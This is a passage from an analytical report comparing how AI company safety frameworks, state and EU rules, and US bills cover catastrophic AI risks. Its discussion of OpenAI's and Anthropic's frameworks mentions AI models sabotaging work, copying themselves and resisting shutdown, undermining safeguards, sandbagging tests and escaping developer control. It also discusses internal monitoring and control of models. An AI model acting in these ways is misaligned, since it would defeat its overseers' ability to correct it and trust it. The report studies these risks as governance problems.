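|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Automatic filters, vetted access to unfiltered models, and rewards for finding ways round the safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
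| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | The same protections for more uses, and advice to governments on early detection | The same argument for well-funded groups |
| Commit sabotage in settings where people rely on it heavily | Regular reports on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
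| Automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI itself | Records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems | Arguments covering hostile states, misaligned models and malicious insiders |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only kinds of misuse with their own thresholds. Cyberattacks have none, although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

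Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore promotes its recommendations for the industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

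The most unusual recommendation comes from Anthropic, which thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". That is a considerable change from May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard had to withstand.

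But the controls on the chief executive are only a recommendation. Anthropic's own plan is to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from the published principles for its models. This could expose an attempt to build a secret loyalty into a model, but the warning would help only if the people who receive it can act on it. The argument about careless rivals also seems weak here, because requiring a second person to approve the chief executive's access to a model would set a company back far less than a long pause, which could make it lose its lead.

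These controls are already relevant. One way to reach the threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two otherwise would have, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had written a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. By its own account, then, Anthropic has reached the stage at which a developer should be able to show that its chief executive could not misuse its models.

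### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five conditions. The table applies these conditions to three routes. Its answers are inferences from the conditions, not OpenAI's own assessments.

| Condition | A novice makes a known pathogen | An AI company stages a bloodless coup | Gradual disempowerment |
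|---|---|---|---|
| There is a plausible causal path from AI to severe harm | Yes | Only if loss of freedom counts as severe harm | Only if loss of influence counts as severe harm |
| Tests of the model can track the danger | Yes | Only partly, since much depends on who controls it | No |
| The harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
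| It was not possible with the tools of 2021 | Yes | Yes, if AI replaces the soldiers | Yes, if AI replaces most workers |
| It is immediate or cannot be undone | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it is complete |

A coup or a slow loss of influence could be permanent and still not meet two or three of the conditions. OpenAI excluded persuasion in 2025 partly because many of its dangers need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information.

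OpenAI's framework addresses loss of control in several places. It tracks self-improvement because rapid progress could outpace the company's ability to keep control of a model. OpenAI is also researching whether models can copy themselves and resist shutdown, undermine their safeguards, or deliberately do badly in tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that, of the tracked capabilities, only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that greatly accelerated AI research but was poor at hacking would need tighter security against theft, but not necessarily safeguards against the model's own actions. As a possible remedy, OpenAI says it may require a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is highly capable in any tracked area and can also act on its own for long periods.

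A model has already reached the framework's highest level, "Critical". The April 2025 version did not specify safeguards for that level, and committed OpenAI to halt development of any model that reached it until the company had specified them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework while its Astra model approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. New monitoring for the model added a computing overhead of about 20%. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI described stronger safeguards for its release.

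### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, puts part of the technical plan into practice. It covers misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as misalignment and AI that can do AI research. Harmful manipulation is the area closest to the persuasion risks that OpenAI excluded. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then finding the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for each.

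The framework has a gap similar to the one in the technical plan. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind requires safeguards on its use "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". An outsider seeking help with a cyberattack would face filters and monitoring, but the framework does not require them for an executive using the same model inside the company. The company does extend the requirement to high-risk internal use of models that can automate AI research, but its main concern there is what the model might do.

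All three companies also allow for weaker safeguards if a rival is careless. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system, provided it announces the change, stays more protective than that developer and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, but its board must then approve the risk report. These exceptions are understandable, since safeguards on one model achieve less when criminals can use another. But the frameworks do little to reduce competition, and if every company used its exception, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

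### Laws and bills

California's SB 53 counts a catastrophe only if a single incident causes enough deaths, injuries or damage and the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaped the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. Large developers have to consider dangers from models they use internally, including models that get around oversight. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer need not plan for a president who uses AI to extend power legally.

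Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks to society, such as concentration of power. This is more than California requires, but each company decides whether its model poses any of these other risks.

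Laws and company plans overlap partly because lawmakers borrowed from the companies. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the new legal requirements. If lawmakers adopt the companies' list of risks and companies then report on whether they comply with it, a route missing from the original list may never be added.

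Three proposals in the US Congress would give the government a larger role, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that affect which routes they could close:

- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the regulator used its power to block models.
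- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would help against misuse by customers, but approval at release comes too late if a model escapes during development or a chief executive uses it in secret.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, where they might notice either problem. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could slow a race, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

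Amodei's proposals for pacing have a similar aim. None of these measures would by itself stop a government from misusing AI.

### The plans compared

In this table, "addressed" means a plan or law includes measures against the route, whatever their quality. "Named only" means it mentions the route, or a category that includes it, without such measures. The table omits the bills because their coverage would depend heavily on how a regulator used its powers.

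| Plan or law | Misuse by small groups | Loss of control | Power concentration | War | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Addressed | Addressed | Absent for the developer's own leaders | Named only | Named only |
| Anthropic | Addressed | Addressed | Addressed, weakly | Named only | Absent |
| OpenAI | Addressed | Addressed | Named only | Absent | Absent |
| Google DeepMind | Addressed | Addressed | Absent for the developer's own leaders | Named only | Named only |
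| EU Code of Practice | Addressed | Addressed | Named only | Absent | Absent |
| California's SB 53 | Addressed | Addressed | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Several of these entries depend on a few words. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", which could lead to war. But its measures are meant to stop theft, sabotage and misuse, and would do little to reassure a state that feared falling behind. OpenAI writes that its approach to Critical capabilities must withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)". That could include a plotter on its staff, but the framework describes no specific controls on the company's leaders. Google DeepMind mentions "structural risks" only as one way that AI that does AI research could lead to severe harm. War and gradual disempowerment are both structural risks, but the framework sets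 no threshold for either.

The table also shows that the plans do little to fill one another's gaps. All six documents cover misuse and loss of control, and none contains measures aimed at preventing war or gradual disempowerment. The gap is less serious for war than the table suggests, because governments have diplomats and treaties for preventing wars in general, but no comparable institution exists for preventing gradual disempowerment.

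### Why the same routes are missing

#### They are hard to measure

A framework based on capability thresholds needs tests that show when a model has crossed one. A company can test whether a model knows how to grow a dangerous virus, but testing a model cannot show whether a government will stop listening to its citizens, because that depends on what many institutions do with many models. Someone could still measure this process outside the laboratory, for example by counting the public decisions that officials no longer have time to check. A statistics office would be better placed to do this than an AI company, but so far these plans do not assign the work to anyone.

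#### They are outside a developer's power

No company can negotiate a treaty between the United States and China or decide how a state treats people whose labour it no longer needs. Google DeepMind adds that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant organisation adopts them. These limits are a good reason for a company not to promise results, but a weaker reason to leave these routes out of its plan, because a developer still decides which armed forces to supply and on what conditions. Governments do have these powers, so they don't have the same excuse, though California could not make peace between countries either.

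#### They concern the developer itself

Neither explanation accounts for the weak coverage of coups by AI companies. A developer has complete authority over its own internal rules, and it could measure the danger fairly easily by checking how many people it would take to retrain a model in secret or switch off its monitoring.

A likelier explanation is that the people who approve the plans are the people such rules would restrict. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decision on whether a risk report is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees those leaders. These arrangements are common in business and need not involve bad faith, but they make it unwise to rely on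 a company's own plan for this route. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires specific limits on what the head of an AI company can do with its models.

### How good is the coverage?

A plan can address a route badly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Its best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still too limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought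 the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

Anthropic's policy allows for this kind of argument. In it, Anthropic expects the case against sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first and to need better evidence as the danger becomes harder to rule out. But capability limitations are reassuring only until models improve. Three weeks after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it expected AI progress to double in speed.

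The other companies' coverage also depends heavily on their own judgement. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update's lower thresholds, which are meant to catch significant dangers earlier, but finds the new governance section thin and the company's accountability to outsiders limited. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", and its guidelines are still early.

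Such work could greatly improve existing coverage without extending it to more routes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards at every stage from research to release, including isolated test environments and close monitoring of models inside the company. These address misuse and misalignment, the two routes that OpenAI's framework already covered, so they should not be counted as progress on the other routes. Working on these two may still be the best use of the company's time, since METR's review shows how much work remains on loss of control alone.

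### A plan that is partial on purpose

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, deals openly with a single route. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, starts from how much political will there is to prevent a catastrophe and asks what people could do with it. There are five plans in all, and these four show how the time for safety work shrinks as support falls:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly and under control.
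- **Plan B:** the American government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work.
- **Plan C:** the leading company uses its own lead, of two to nine months, to work on misalignment. It then hands the work over to AI quickly, even if the arrangement is "janky".
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support from its employer.

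Greenblatt's plans, like Barnett and Scher's four scenarios, cover more than one possible future, but they address only misalignment. The title makes that limit clear, so readers should not mistake the plans for a complete answer to catastrophic risk.

The plans still affect other routes, each in its own way. The cooperation in Plan A would ease the race between states, which would make war less likely. Plan B could make war more likely if rival states saw the American lead as a threat. Under Plan C, one company would be months ahead of everyone else and would be handing its most important work to AI, which is close to the exclusive access that Forethought considers a risk factor for a coup. A company that followed Plan C would need separate safeguards against a coup by its own leaders, such as a rule that no one person can change what the AI is trained to do.
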